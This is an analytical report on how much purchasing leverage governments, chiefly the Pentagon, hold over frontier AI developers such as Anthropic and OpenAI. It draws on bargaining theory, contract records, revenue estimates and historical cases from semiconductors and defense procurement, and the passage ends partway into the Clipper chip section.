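# How much purchasing leverage governments hold over frontier AI developers

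## What purchasing leverage is and how to measure it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Governments buy from all four, although most of the companies' revenue comes from other customers. Governments often want terms that developers don't normally offer, such as a discount or a contract without the usual limits on use. Sometimes they want the model to behave differently. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom turns down a request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) draws on contract papers that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain.

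Purchasing leverage is a buyer's ability to change what a seller does by offering, withholding or ending purchases. Governments also have sovereign power, which lets them regulate, license, ban or compel whether or not they buy anything. They tend to use both in a dispute, so much of the difficulty in measuring purchasing leverage is separating its effects from those of sovereign power.

### What governments buy, and through whom

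The simplest product is a subscription to a chat assistant, for which an agency pays a fee per user. Agencies that write their own software can instead connect it to the model and pay for the amount of text or images it processes. Both products are roughly the same as what a bank or a law firm gets. Models on classified networks take more work, because someone has to install them on systems cut off from the public internet and support them with staff who hold security clearances.

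In July 2025 the Pentagon reached agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that each agreement was worth up to $200 million and that the resulting prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks. The $200 million is a contract ceiling, the most the buyer may spend, and actual spending can fall far below it. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so even full spending would have averaged $100 million a year.

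The money can reach a developer by several routes. An agency may sign with the developer directly, buy from a reseller that already holds government contracts, or use the model through a cloud provider, which offers it alongside rented computing. A defense contractor may also build the model into a larger product, as with the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the US military uses for targeting. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the data analytics company Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, and that the tools inside it include models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

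Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that a developer dealing directly with the Pentagon has different leverage from one whose model is built into a contractor's platform. In the second case, the limits on use may depend on an agreement between the developer and the contractor that the government did not sign. Replacing the model may also require the contractor to rebuild part of its product. Counting only the developer's own government contracts misses some of its direct revenue, which is everything it earns from sales to government bodies, including sales through resellers and cloud providers.

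### Bargaining power as a comparison of losses

Economists' standard approach to such disputes goes back to Nash's *The Bargaining Problem*. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) explains it with a house sale. The owner will accept no less than £50,000 and the buyer will pay up to £70,000, so a deal creates £20,000 of gains, called the surplus, for them to divide. If both are equally impatient, they will probably settle on £60,000.

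Now suppose that if the talks collapsed, the owner would make a £3,000 profit by selling to someone else and the buyer would gain £7,000 from a different house. Only £10,000 of the surplus then depends on their agreement, and splitting it evenly gives a price of £58,000. If the owner's profit elsewhere were £8,000 instead, the price would be £60,500. A party's outside option is what it can get without the deal, and a better outside option usually means a better price.

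The same idea can be put in terms of losses. Inderst, in *The Economics of Buyer Power*, argues that bargaining power typically depends on the total loss that each side suffers or inflicts when negotiations fail. A buyer's share of the seller's sales is only one input. For a government and an AI developer, the two losses are:

*Seller's loss = profit on direct revenue + profit on indirect exposure + expected cost of sovereign power − refusal gains*

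*Buyer's loss = replacement cost*

Profit on direct revenue comes first because a developer that loses a contract also stops paying to serve it. The true loss can be smaller than that profit. Inderst notes that a supplier with fixed capacity may be able to sell it to somebody else, as a developer short of computing power could. The OECD's *Buying Power of Multiproduct Retailers* (1999) describes a buyer with strong leverage from direct sales, the American retailer Toys "R" Us, which accounted for about 30% of the sales of the top ten toy manufacturers. Those manufacturers were already selling as much as they could through other shops, so they had nowhere else to sell the toys if the chain dropped them.

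Indirect exposure means sales to other customers that a developer could lose because those customers depend on the government. A software firm with military contracts may drop a model that the military has rejected. According to Axios' *AI policy's new power center*, Anthropic's lawyer told a court in March 2026 that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts after the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk. These customers ranged from drug companies to financial technology firms. Anthropic was seeking relief from the court, and a request to pause is not yet a lost sale, but the figure suggests that indirect exposure can reach well beyond defense suppliers.

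Refusal gains, the support a developer wins from staff, customers or investors by saying no, reduce a government's leverage. During the same dispute, a user boycott of OpenAI helped push Anthropic's Claude to first place in Apple's App Store, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic's position, Tillipman writes. Downloads don't necessarily bring profit, and it is hard to say how long such support lasts. A public refusal may also change the bargaining itself. Muthoo shows that a negotiator who has made a promise to its own constituency gains strength when breaking the promise would be damaging, because the other side knows the negotiator cannot easily give way. If both sides make conflicting promises of this kind, they may reach a stalemate that neither wanted.

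Replacement cost is what the buyer loses by switching supplier, including money, time and any drop in quality. Because a government does not earn a profit, its loss has to be estimated as what it would pay to avoid the disruption, and that figure is probably the least certain in the comparison. When replacement cost is high, the buyer becomes dependent on its supplier, a condition known as lock-in. Toh and Mullins argue that the US military has in some cases become so reliant on a single vendor that it has little freedom to move to a better or more secure product. One way to guard against lock-in is to buy from several developers at once, as the Pentagon did in 2025. In Muthoo's account, the more patient party gets the larger share, so a defense department weakens its bargaining position when it says publicly that it must adopt AI quickly.

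### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $10 billion a year, of which one government agency pays $20 million, or 0.2%. Half of that payment is profit, so losing the contract would cost the developer $10 million. Switching to a rival would cost the agency $30 million in testing, staff retraining and months of using a worse tool. The agency demands a change to the model that would cost the developer $25 million to make.

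The developer should refuse, since it would be spending $25 million to protect $10 million. The deal is worth $10 million to the developer and $30 million to the agency, so an even split of the $40 million total would leave each with $20 million, which implies that the agency should pay $10 million more. More generally, under an even split, whichever side would lose more without the deal concedes half the difference between the two losses.

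Indirect exposure can make the developer's loss much larger. If $1 billion of its sales go to companies that also work for the government, and a fifth of this business would leave after a break, the developer would also lose $200 million in sales and $100 million in profit. Its total loss rises from $10 million to $110 million while the agency's stays at $30 million, and an even split now predicts a concession worth $40 million. The $25 million change is well below that amount, even though the contract is the same size.

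Gains from refusing can undo much of this. If refusing would bring in $60 million of extra profit from new customers and retained staff, the developer's loss falls to $50 million and the predicted concession to $10 million, which is again too little to secure the change.

These are absolute amounts, but proportions matter when a loss could threaten a company's survival or its access to funding. The OECD's 1998 rule of thumb, which Inderst quotes, is that a retailer has power over a supplier if dropping its product would cut the retailer's profit by, for example, 0.1% and the supplier's by 10%. The invented contract provides only 0.2% of the developer's profit, one-fiftieth of the supplier's loss in that example. By either approach, the contract alone is too small to give the government much leverage. With indirect exposure included, the developer would still lose only 2.2% of its profit.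 It could yield because fighting would cost more, or it might fight because it could absorb the loss.

A threat to leave also works only if the other side believes it. In Muthoo's house sale, an owner who can already get £60,000 gains nothing from a rival offer of £59,000, because the buyer knows she would not take it, but an offer of £61,000 would raise the price. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this prediction in *An outside option experiment* against the older assumption that every fallback shifts the deal, and found that the prediction performed well. The agency in the example would lose $30 million by leaving. If it values the change to the model at only $15 million, the developer can reasonably expect it to stay, and the $110 million may not affect the deal. That sum matters again if there is a real chance that anger or politics will end the talks. High replacement costs therefore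 hurt a government both by shifting the split toward the developer and by making the government's threats easier to ignore.

### Why governments are rarely monopsonists

A government can be a large customer of a frontier AI developer without being able to dictate terms. A market with one buyer, or one buyer large enough to set terms, is called a monopsony. *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels* (May and Lee, 2022) explains that when a single buyer facing many small sellers purchases less, the price falls because the sellers have no other buyer. Farm produce and labour are the usual examples. Where a few buyers meet a few sellers with market power of their own, the paper treats the outcome as a matter of bargaining, which better describes governments and frontier AI developers.

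Classified networks are a partial exception. A national government is the only buyer of models for its own secret systems, so it could have strong leverage over a company that made nothing else. The OECD calls a firm trapped by investments made for a single buyer a "captive supplier". A frontier developer is captive only to the extent of what it spends on adapting its model and getting security clearances for its staff, because it can sell the model itself to many other buyers.

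A supplier under pressure has three broad options. It can comply by changing its terms or its product. It can resist by continuing to offer the product on its own terms, perhaps while suing, and leaving the government to decide how to respond. Or it can exit by giving up the contract or the whole line of business. The money at stake affects all three choices, but a company may exit even when staying makes financial sense, if its staff or founders object strongly enough to the work.

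### The government as buyer and as sovereign

US contract law distinguishes between the government's roles as contracting party and as sovereign. *Let the Government Contract*, a 2012 article in the *Public Contract Law Journal*, discusses court decisions about the government's duties in the first role. Under a related doctrine, a general law that prevents the government from keeping a contract can sometimes excuse it from paying damages. The aim is to treat the government like a private party in the same circumstances.

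By that comparison, a threat counts as purchasing leverage if a private customer with the same budget could have made it. Threats to end a contract or move to a competitor pass this test. So does a threat to make suppliers stop using a product, since a large manufacturer can tell its own suppliers to do that. Threats to ban a company's exports or to issue an official finding that its technology endangers national security fail, because no private customer can do either.

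Some powers fall between the two. Tillipman notes that under ordinary federal contracts the government can end a deal for its own convenience or order changes to the work, and the contractor must usually keep performing while it disputes payment. The government can therefore keep using a product during a dispute, so a long dispute does it less harm. But these powers exist only where there is a contract, and under the more flexible "other transaction" agreements that the Pentagon reportedly used for AI, they depend largely on what the parties negotiated. It seems fairest to count them as an unusually strong form of purchasing leverage.

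Public accounts often fail to distinguish the government's purchasing from its other powers. Axios wrote that the Pentagon had shown it could reshape the AI industry "with a single contract decision", but the customers who asked to leave Anthropic did so after a formal security designation, which is a much stronger measure than cancelling an order. Their reaction may partly reflect the government's purchases from them and partly fear of what else an angry government might do. The count of 100 doesn't show how much each contributed.

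The invented developer shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that the government responds to a refusal with a measure that costs the developer $1 billion in profit. That adds an expected cost of $100 million, which raises the developer's net loss from $50 million to $150 million and the predicted concession to $60 million. If the developer complies, an observer who sees the $20 million contract may conclude that the contract was the reason, although it accounts for $10 million of the $210 million at risk, before subtracting what the developer would gain by refusing.

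*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended bargaining theory to cases where threats play a role. Government threats, like commercial ones, depend on whether the other side believes they will be carried out. Muthoo gives the example of a corrupt policeman who has caught a thief with a million dollars. The policeman can demand half, but a harsher legal penalty does not let him demand more, because reporting the thief would leave him with nothing. A government that needs a developer's model is in a similar position if its harshest measure would also cut off its own supply. The analogy is weaker when the government wants to set an example for other suppliers, since it may then accept a loss in one dispute to gain in the next. It fails when the government can compel the company to keep supplying.

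None of these powers comes from the purchase itself. A foreign ministry that spent the same $20 million, but had no authority over the developer and no power over its other customers, would have only the leverage measured in the first calculation, in which the buyer had more to lose than the developer.

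## How much of AI developers' revenue comes from governments

If the Pentagon spent every dollar that its best-known agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allow, it would provide 0.15% to 0.2% of each company's current revenue, close to the 0.2% that the invented developer earned from the agency. Federal records show that the Pentagon has committed far less than that. Sales through contractors and cloud providers raise the total, probably to between 0.7% and 2.6% of revenue for Anthropic.

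### The July 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the four awards, each with a $200 million ceiling, on July 14, 2025. The developers were to build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. OpenAI had won its award a month earlier.

The government commits money only by obligating it, which creates a legal duty to pay. When OpenAI's award was announced, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon had obligated just under $2 million, or 1% of the award's headline figure.

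Nine months later this had hardly changed. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a republished federal contract record for OpenAI's agreement, still showed $2.0 million obligated when last updated on March 31, 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999. HigherGov's records for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and a company called AIQ Phase LLC (*HQ08832590015*) also give a value of $1,999,998. xAI presumably signed through AIQ Phase, since the four agreements have consecutive numbers and the CDAO named only four winners.

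These entries account for about $8 million of an advertised $800 million. The true total is probably higher. Anthropic's entry dates from August 2025, a month after the award, so it would not include anything the Pentagon added later. Other contracts may also fund the classified tools that grew out of the prototypes. Still, the $200 million figure is a poor guide to what any developer has received. By March 2026, the $200 million agreement had committed less money to OpenAI than a one-year agreement with US Cyber Command for "AI platform training", which HigherGov lists at $3.5 million.

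### The agreements as a share of revenue

Even if the Pentagon spent the full amount, or $100 million a year, that would equal about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue and 0.2% of OpenAI's. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is $67.2 billion a year at that pace. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The $2 million obligation equals about 0.003% of Anthropic's annualized revenue.

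The share was several times larger when the companies signed their contracts. OpenAI's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had just reached $10 billion, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $19 billion around the start of March 2026, at the height of its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026).

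| Developer and date | Annualized revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $10 billion | 1.0% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | about $14 billion | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, early March 2026 | $19 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | about $46 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $67.2 billion | 0.15% |
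| OpenAI, November 2026 | about $50 billion | 0.2% |

The second-quarter figure follows from Mowshowitz's report that revenue grew 45% over the next three months. Run rates and quarterly results are slightly different measures, so small changes in the table don't mean much, but the trend is clear. Unless the Pentagon's spending grew as fast as other customers' spending, it lost most of its leverage from this agreement in under a year, without any action by either side.

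The profit at stake is even smaller. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that Anthropic kept about 44% of its second-quarter revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. At that margin, losing $100 million in annual sales would reduce profit by about $44 million a year. Anthropic might recover part of this, because the freed computing power is unlikely to sit idle for long. The company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more.

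In a statement during the dispute, Anthropic said it had already given up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The company was defending its patriotism and had reason to estimate high, but that decision probably still cost it more than the Pentagon agreement could have paid.

### Sales that the contract records miss

Adding up contracts in a developer's own name would give a very low total. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, found only one Anthropic contract, a State Department award worth $18,960, on USAspending, the government's public spending database. Yet the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs, NASA and several other agencies suspended or removed Claude after the president told them to stop using it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District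 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Most of these agencies must have been getting Claude by some other route. The order mentions one such route, partner platforms, through which the Pentagon had used a special government version of Claude since March 2025. Some agencies may also have paid almost nothing, because Anthropic and its rivals offered federal agencies nominal prices from August 2025.

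According to Sacra, a company that researches private firms, Anthropic's prospectus shows that no single customer provided more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest together provided about 25%. US accounting rules treat the federal government as one customer in such disclosures, so its direct purchases should have made up no more than 10% of revenue. The government's total share could be higher, because a sale through a cloud provider may count as a sale to the provider.

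The public knows less about the other three. OpenAI filed for a share offering in June 2026, according to PitchBook, but the filing is confidential, so it gives outsiders no breakdown of customers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, doesn't report government revenue separately from the rest of its cloud business. Many of its government customers are buying computing and storage, with AI as an extra. A $48 million contract with the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs military supply, pays for what Google Cloud calls an "AI-ready cloud foundation", and it would be hard to say how much of that is revenue from a frontier model. Either way, the sums are small compared with Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion, to which an extra $100 million would add about 0.03%.

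xAI may be the most exposed of the four. Its revenue is much lower than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so the same $100 million would be a larger share. Since February 2026 it has also belonged to the rocket company SpaceX, which counts NASA and the Pentagon among its main customers. A government that wanted to put pressure on xAI could threaten its owner's launch contracts, which are worth far more than any AI agreement.

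### What Anthropic's executives told the court

The most detailed figures for any developer come from Anthropic executives' sworn statements in the lawsuit the company filed on March 9, 2026. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters summary of them. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector sales, expected recurring revenue from public-sector customers to exceed $500 million a year in 2026. Existing and expected Pentagon contracts accounted for more than $150 million of recurring revenue. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue might be at risk from Pentagon work alone. He estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions of dollars".

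Ramasamy's $500 million figure is the best public basis for estimating direct revenue from governments. It was 2.6% of Anthropic's run rate in early March and is 0.7% of the third-quarter pace. The share would have stayed near 2.6% if public-sector sales grew as fast as the rest of the business after March, but that seems unlikely in a year when the president told agencies to stop buying. Ramasamy also said that this revenue could "disappear altogether" if defense contractors cut ties, which suggests that much of it reaches Anthropic through contractors.

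By another of Rao's figures, Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients that depend on the Pentagon. This is not a share of the company's total sales, and neither the newspaper's summary nor the court's order gives the size of that client group.

By Anthropic's own figures, losing the Pentagon as a customer was a small part of the threat to its revenue. Rao's "multiple billions" must mean at least $2 billion, about 13 times the recurring revenue that Ramasamy tied to Pentagon contracts. Nearly all of the difference is indirect exposure. Rao's estimate allowed for the chance that customers would take a "maximal reading" of the order from Pentagon head Pete Hegseth, who had announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

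The executives had reason to give high estimates of the harm. Anthropic was asking for a preliminary injunction, an emergency order that suspends the government's actions while a case proceeds. To get one, a company has to show that it will suffer harm that winning the case later would not repair. The executives were under oath, which deters false statements, but a forecast worded with "could" and "may" can be high without being false.

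Anthropic was more reassuring in public, telling customers that the formal designation "plainly applies only" to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The two accounts can both be true, since the public statement described the legal effect of the Pentagon's letter, while the sworn estimates assumed that many customers would obey Hegseth's much broader announcement. But in April, an appeals court considering the designation quoted the public statement and concluded that the amount of harm was "not fully clear", in a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The court added that some evidence suggested a financial benefit from refusing.

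Axios reported that worried customers had asked to pause or cancel, but the Northern District of California's order describes only anxious inquiries, made by more than a hundred businesses.

The estimates were never fully tested, because the district court suspended the government's actions on March 26, before most customers had to choose. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled by the third quarter, so the worst outcome did not happen, but we can't tell from this growth what would have happened without the injunction. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still treats the dispute as a risk in its prospectus. The risk again involves customers other than the government, who may delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections.

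### Suppliers that depend on the government

Traditional defense contractors depend much more on government revenue than frontier AI developers do. The US government provided 73% of the $71 billion in sales that Lockheed Martin, the maker of the F-35 fighter, reported for 2024. At Palantir, which also sells software to companies, government customers in the US and abroad provided about 55% of revenue that year. A government that stopped buying would threaten the survival of either firm. Both also have products and staff built around government work, so they are much closer to the OECD's captive supplier than any frontier developer is.

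At its third-quarter revenue pace, Anthropic would need to earn about $37 billion a year from governments to depend on them as heavily as Palantir did. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included about $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI. If all of this had gone to Anthropic, it would have made up 20% of the company's annualized revenue.

Very little of that money buys frontier models. Around $9.4 billion of the request was for uncrewed aircraft, and much of the rest was for vessels, ground vehicles and the software that connects them. If the four developers each received $100 million a year, they would receive $400 million in total, or 3% of the request. The roughly $8 million in the contract records is 0.06%. A large "AI budget" can therefore give the Pentagon substantial leverage over drone makers but almost none over the companies that train frontier models.

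### Whether future sales matter more

A developer might reasonably care more about what the government will pay in ten years than about what it pays now, and the companies' behavior supports this. Anthropic went through an 18-month vetting process to obtain a Top Secret facility clearance, which would make little sense for a $2 million obligation. Developers have also accepted nominal prices from civilian agencies, presumably hoping to charge more later. That hope has some basis, since the General Services Administration (GSA) has since announced an agreement under which agencies pay for ChatGPT according to use, at a discount.

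Forecasts of the eventual market vary widely. Ramasamy told the court that Anthropic's public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company expected the business to reach multiple billions of dollars within five years. Unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Anthropic would lose tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years if the designation stayed in place.

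These are large sums, but the developers expect their other business to grow as well. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion, the price under discussion earlier in 2026. If public-sector sales reached $5 billion a year by then, a fairly generous reading of Ramasamy's forecast, they would be 1.1% to 1.4% of that revenue. The insiders' figure, taken as $50 billion spread over five years, comes to $10 billion a year, or 2% to 3%, and that includes sales to other customers. Future sales raise the dollar amount at stake, but on these numbers governments would remain minor customers.

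Another weakness of using future business as leverage is that promises of it don't bind the buyer. The Pentagon's original agreement with OpenAI could have grown a hundredfold under its ceiling, but at the last public count it had grown by one dollar. A developer that gives up something today for contracts in 2030 is also betting on a later administration's policies.

The argument would be stronger if commercial growth slowed. PitchBook's range reflects what investors need to happen and may be far too high. If Anthropic's revenue levelled off at its third-quarter pace while public-sector sales still reached $5 billion, governments would provide about 7% of the total. That share would be far below Palantir's, but close to the level at which, by the OECD's rule of thumb, a buyer begins to have real power over its supplier. Anthropic was also more vulnerable in March 2026, when it still needed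 to raise money and Rao warned that the dispute could undermine investors' confidence and make funding more expensive. By October it had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and could have absorbed even a loss of several billion dollars without returning to investors.

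## How the Pentagon stopped being the main buyer of advanced technology

In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies shipped. By 1968 its share had fallen to 37%, although it was spending nearly 30 times as much. Its influence over chipmakers shrank because demand from other buyers, which its own early orders had helped to create, grew even faster.

### The government as first customer

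An integrated circuit, or microchip, combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor material. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958, without government funding, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor soon saw how to manufacture them commercially. Private customers were wary of chips. *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper on the industry (Slomovic, 1988), reports that IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. NASA took the risk, announcing in 1962 that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use chips, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

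| Year | All US chip shipments | Bought by the US government | Government share | Bought by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | $0 |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | $1 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | $6 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | $22 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | $70 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | $130 million |
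| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | $197 million |

Slomovic takes these figures from a 1971 study by Tilton, who had to estimate the government's purchases for the first three years. They cover NASA and several civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon, and the Pentagon may not have been the largest buyer. FedTech (2018), citing a PBS documentary, reports that NASA alone was buying 60% of American-made chips by the mid-1960s. That could be right for 1965, but not for 1966, when all the agencies together bought 53%.

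The government bought all the chips sold in 1962, but this did not give it complete control over the suppliers because chips were a small part of their business. American companies shipped $575 million of semiconductor devices that year, mostly single components such as transistors, and chips were less than 1% of the total. Without the government's chip orders, the suppliers would have lost a promising product but very little current revenue. The government had more leverage from its purchases of semiconductors of all kinds, which were 39% of the market that year.

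The Pentagon used its position as the main buyer mainly to get better products. Its demand for components that worked across a wide range of temperatures helped push the industry from germanium to silicon. It also practiced second-sourcing, in which a supplier shares its know-how with another company so that the buyer has an alternative. This lowered the government's cost of replacing a supplier. But in the middle and late 1950s the military also paid about twice as much per device as private customers did, and according to Slomovic, suppliers saw second-sourcing as useful to them too. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence that they feared losing the orders.

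### How early orders created other buyers

Chips get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Factories learn to make fewer defective ones and to fit more circuits onto each wafer, the thin slice of silicon from which they cut the chips. For one type of memory chip in the 1970s, the price per bit of storage fell to 68% of its previous level each time total production doubled:

*price after n doublings = starting price × 0.68ⁿ*

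Ten doublings of output, roughly a thousandfold increase, would cut the price to about 2% of its starting level. The price of the first chips may have fallen at a different rate, but it also fell as output grew. The government bought chips when almost no private customer would pay the price, and its progress payments gave suppliers cash before the work was finished. As costs fell, computer makers began buying chips, followed by manufacturers of calculators, watches and cars. Commercial demand would probably have come anyway, because computer makers also needed small, reliable circuits, but IBM's decision suggests it would have come later.

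Purchases by other customers grew 33-fold between 1964 and 1968, while the government's roughly tripled. Across all semiconductors, the government's share fell from 48% in 1960 to 12% in 1977, even though its annual purchases doubled to $536 million. Slomovic's last figure, for the mid-1980s, is a military share of 7%. The share is probably lower today because so many chips go into phones and data centers.

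As the military became a smaller customer, chipmakers had less reason to meet its requirements. It wanted chips that could withstand unusual heat and radiation and pass special reliability tests. Suppliers also had to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service, usually much longer than a commercial product stays on sale. Chipmakers preferred to design for the larger commercial market, and by the late 1970s military systems were falling behind the state of the art.

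In 1979 the Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program, which paid companies to develop advanced chips for weapons. Its cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel refused to take part from the start, and several other commercial chipmakers did not bid. They disliked how specialized the chips were and worried that security rules would stop them from using the technology in other products. Years earlier, Bell Labs had told the military about its invention of the transistor only a week before the public announcement, because it worried that the military would classify the device.

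Intel had little financial reason to accept. Each company in the program's final phase received $60 million over three years, and $20 million a year would have been about 2% of Intel's $900 million in semiconductor sales in 1985. The comparison is rough because Intel had declined several years earlier. Anthropic or OpenAI could get $100 million a year from its Pentagon agreement, which is 0.15% to 0.2% of its current revenue. Intel's 2% is at least ten times that share.

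Companies that did join protected their commercial interests. IBM combined the new chips with its own proprietary technology, which the Pentagon could not force it to share with rivals. By 1988 the program's chips had reached only one weapon system, the F-111D jet, while Intel was about to unveil a commercial chip with more than a million transistors. Contractors blamed the slow adoption on the Pentagon's own weapons managers, who were reluctant to risk using new and expensive parts.

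### Defense research as a share of the world's

The Pentagon also lost its dominant position in research. Sargent and Gallo (2021), in *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, calculate that US defense research fell from 36% of world spending on research and development in 1960 to 3.1% in 2019. Multiplying the US share of world spending by the federal share of US spending and the defense share of federal spending gives the same result:

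*1960: 69% × 65% × 81% = 36%*

*2019: 30% × 21% × 49% = 3.1%*

The federal government's share of US research fell the most steeply of the three shares. American companies increased their research spending to more than 15 times its 1960 level after inflation, while federal research spending a little more than doubled. Defense research therefore grew by at least 20% in real terms, even as its share of the world total fell by more than 90%. A narrower official definition of research, in use since 2017, accounts for a small part of the decline.

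In 1960 the Pentagon could influence what companies invented as well as what they manufactured. Sargent and Gallo write that commercial markets now drive the development of AI, processors, robotics and software. When companies in these fields decide what to build next, they usually look first at what businesses and consumers will pay for.

### Buying on commercial terms

By the early 1990s the Pentagon needed products from companies that did not need its business, and its own rules made buying from them difficult. Suppliers had to meet military specifications, disclose their costs and follow special accounting standards. The DOD Acquisition Law Advisory Panel's *Streamlining Defense Acquisition Laws* (1993), an official review of more than 600 laws, found that these requirements led many companies to keep their government and commercial production completely separate. It cited an industry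 association's estimate that the rules and related practices added 30% to 50% to the cost of doing business with the Pentagon. The association's members stood to gain from looser rules, but some companies did stay away. For example, Ericsson did not bid for military mobile-radio work, according to Nextgov's *Remembering just how bad the bad old days were* (1999).

Reformers often cited a story about radios for the 1991 Gulf War. In the panel's version, the US Army placed an emergency order for 6,000 commercial radio receivers and waived every military specification, but no official would waive the rule that the seller certify it was offering its lowest price. Because the radio was widely sold and a false certification could be a felony, nobody at the company would sign. The Japanese government then bought the radios without a certificate, donated them to the Army and counted the cost toward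 its contribution to the war.

Washington Technology's *A Modest Proposal* (1994) names Motorola as the seller but says the Air Force wanted the radios. President Clinton credited this version to an Air Force officer, Lieutenant Colonel Brad Orton. The panel named no company and traced its version to an October 1991 speech by Donald Hicks, a former head of Pentagon research. The accounts agree on the number of radios and on Japan's role, so the story is probably true in outline, though its details are less certain.

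If the panel is right, the obstacle was a contract term backed by criminal law. No private customer could have imposed this term, which made selling to the Pentagon too risky even though both sides wanted the deal. A government's powers over its suppliers can weaken its position as a buyer when those suppliers have plenty of other customers.

The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of October 1994 removed many of these barriers for commercial products. According to Ward & Berry's *Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act*, a law firm's summary, it defined such products broadly and dropped many legal requirements for buying them. Agencies also had to write their requirements, where possible, around products already on the market. Defense Secretary William Perry had already changed the Pentagon's own rule that June, so that managers no longer needed an exemption to depart from military specifications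 and instead had to justify buying anything that was not commercial. The Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement* quotes his example of chips that cost a few dollars in the commercial version and $10 or $20 in the military one. Federal News Network's *Buying commercial in DoD* reports that the Pentagon's purchases of commercial items then rose sharply.

In return for better access to commercial technology, the Pentagon gave up some of its power to specify products, see what they cost to make and audit their sellers. A buyer that accepts commercial terms also tends to be bound by the seller's usual restrictions, which for frontier AI models include limits on how they can be used.

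Critics thought the reform went too far. *Defense Waste & Fraud Camouflaged As Reinventing Government*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes an aircraft part that was commercially available for $24.72 but for which Boeing charged $403.39. POGO blames a loose definition of "commercial" that included products with no large market outside government, which left the Pentagon without competition or cost data to keep prices down. Overcharging is less of a worry with an ordinary AI subscription than with a model adapted for classified networks.

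### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to use its purchases to change what other customers bought. In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a device that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone well enough to defeat a wiretap. Officials feared that criminals would use it. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed a replacement chip, called Clipper, with stronger encryption and a way for police to decrypt calls. Each chip had a secret key, which would be split between two government bodies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a copy of that call's encryption key, itself encrypted with the chip's secret key. Police with legal authority could combine the two parts of the secret key, decrypt the call's key and listen.

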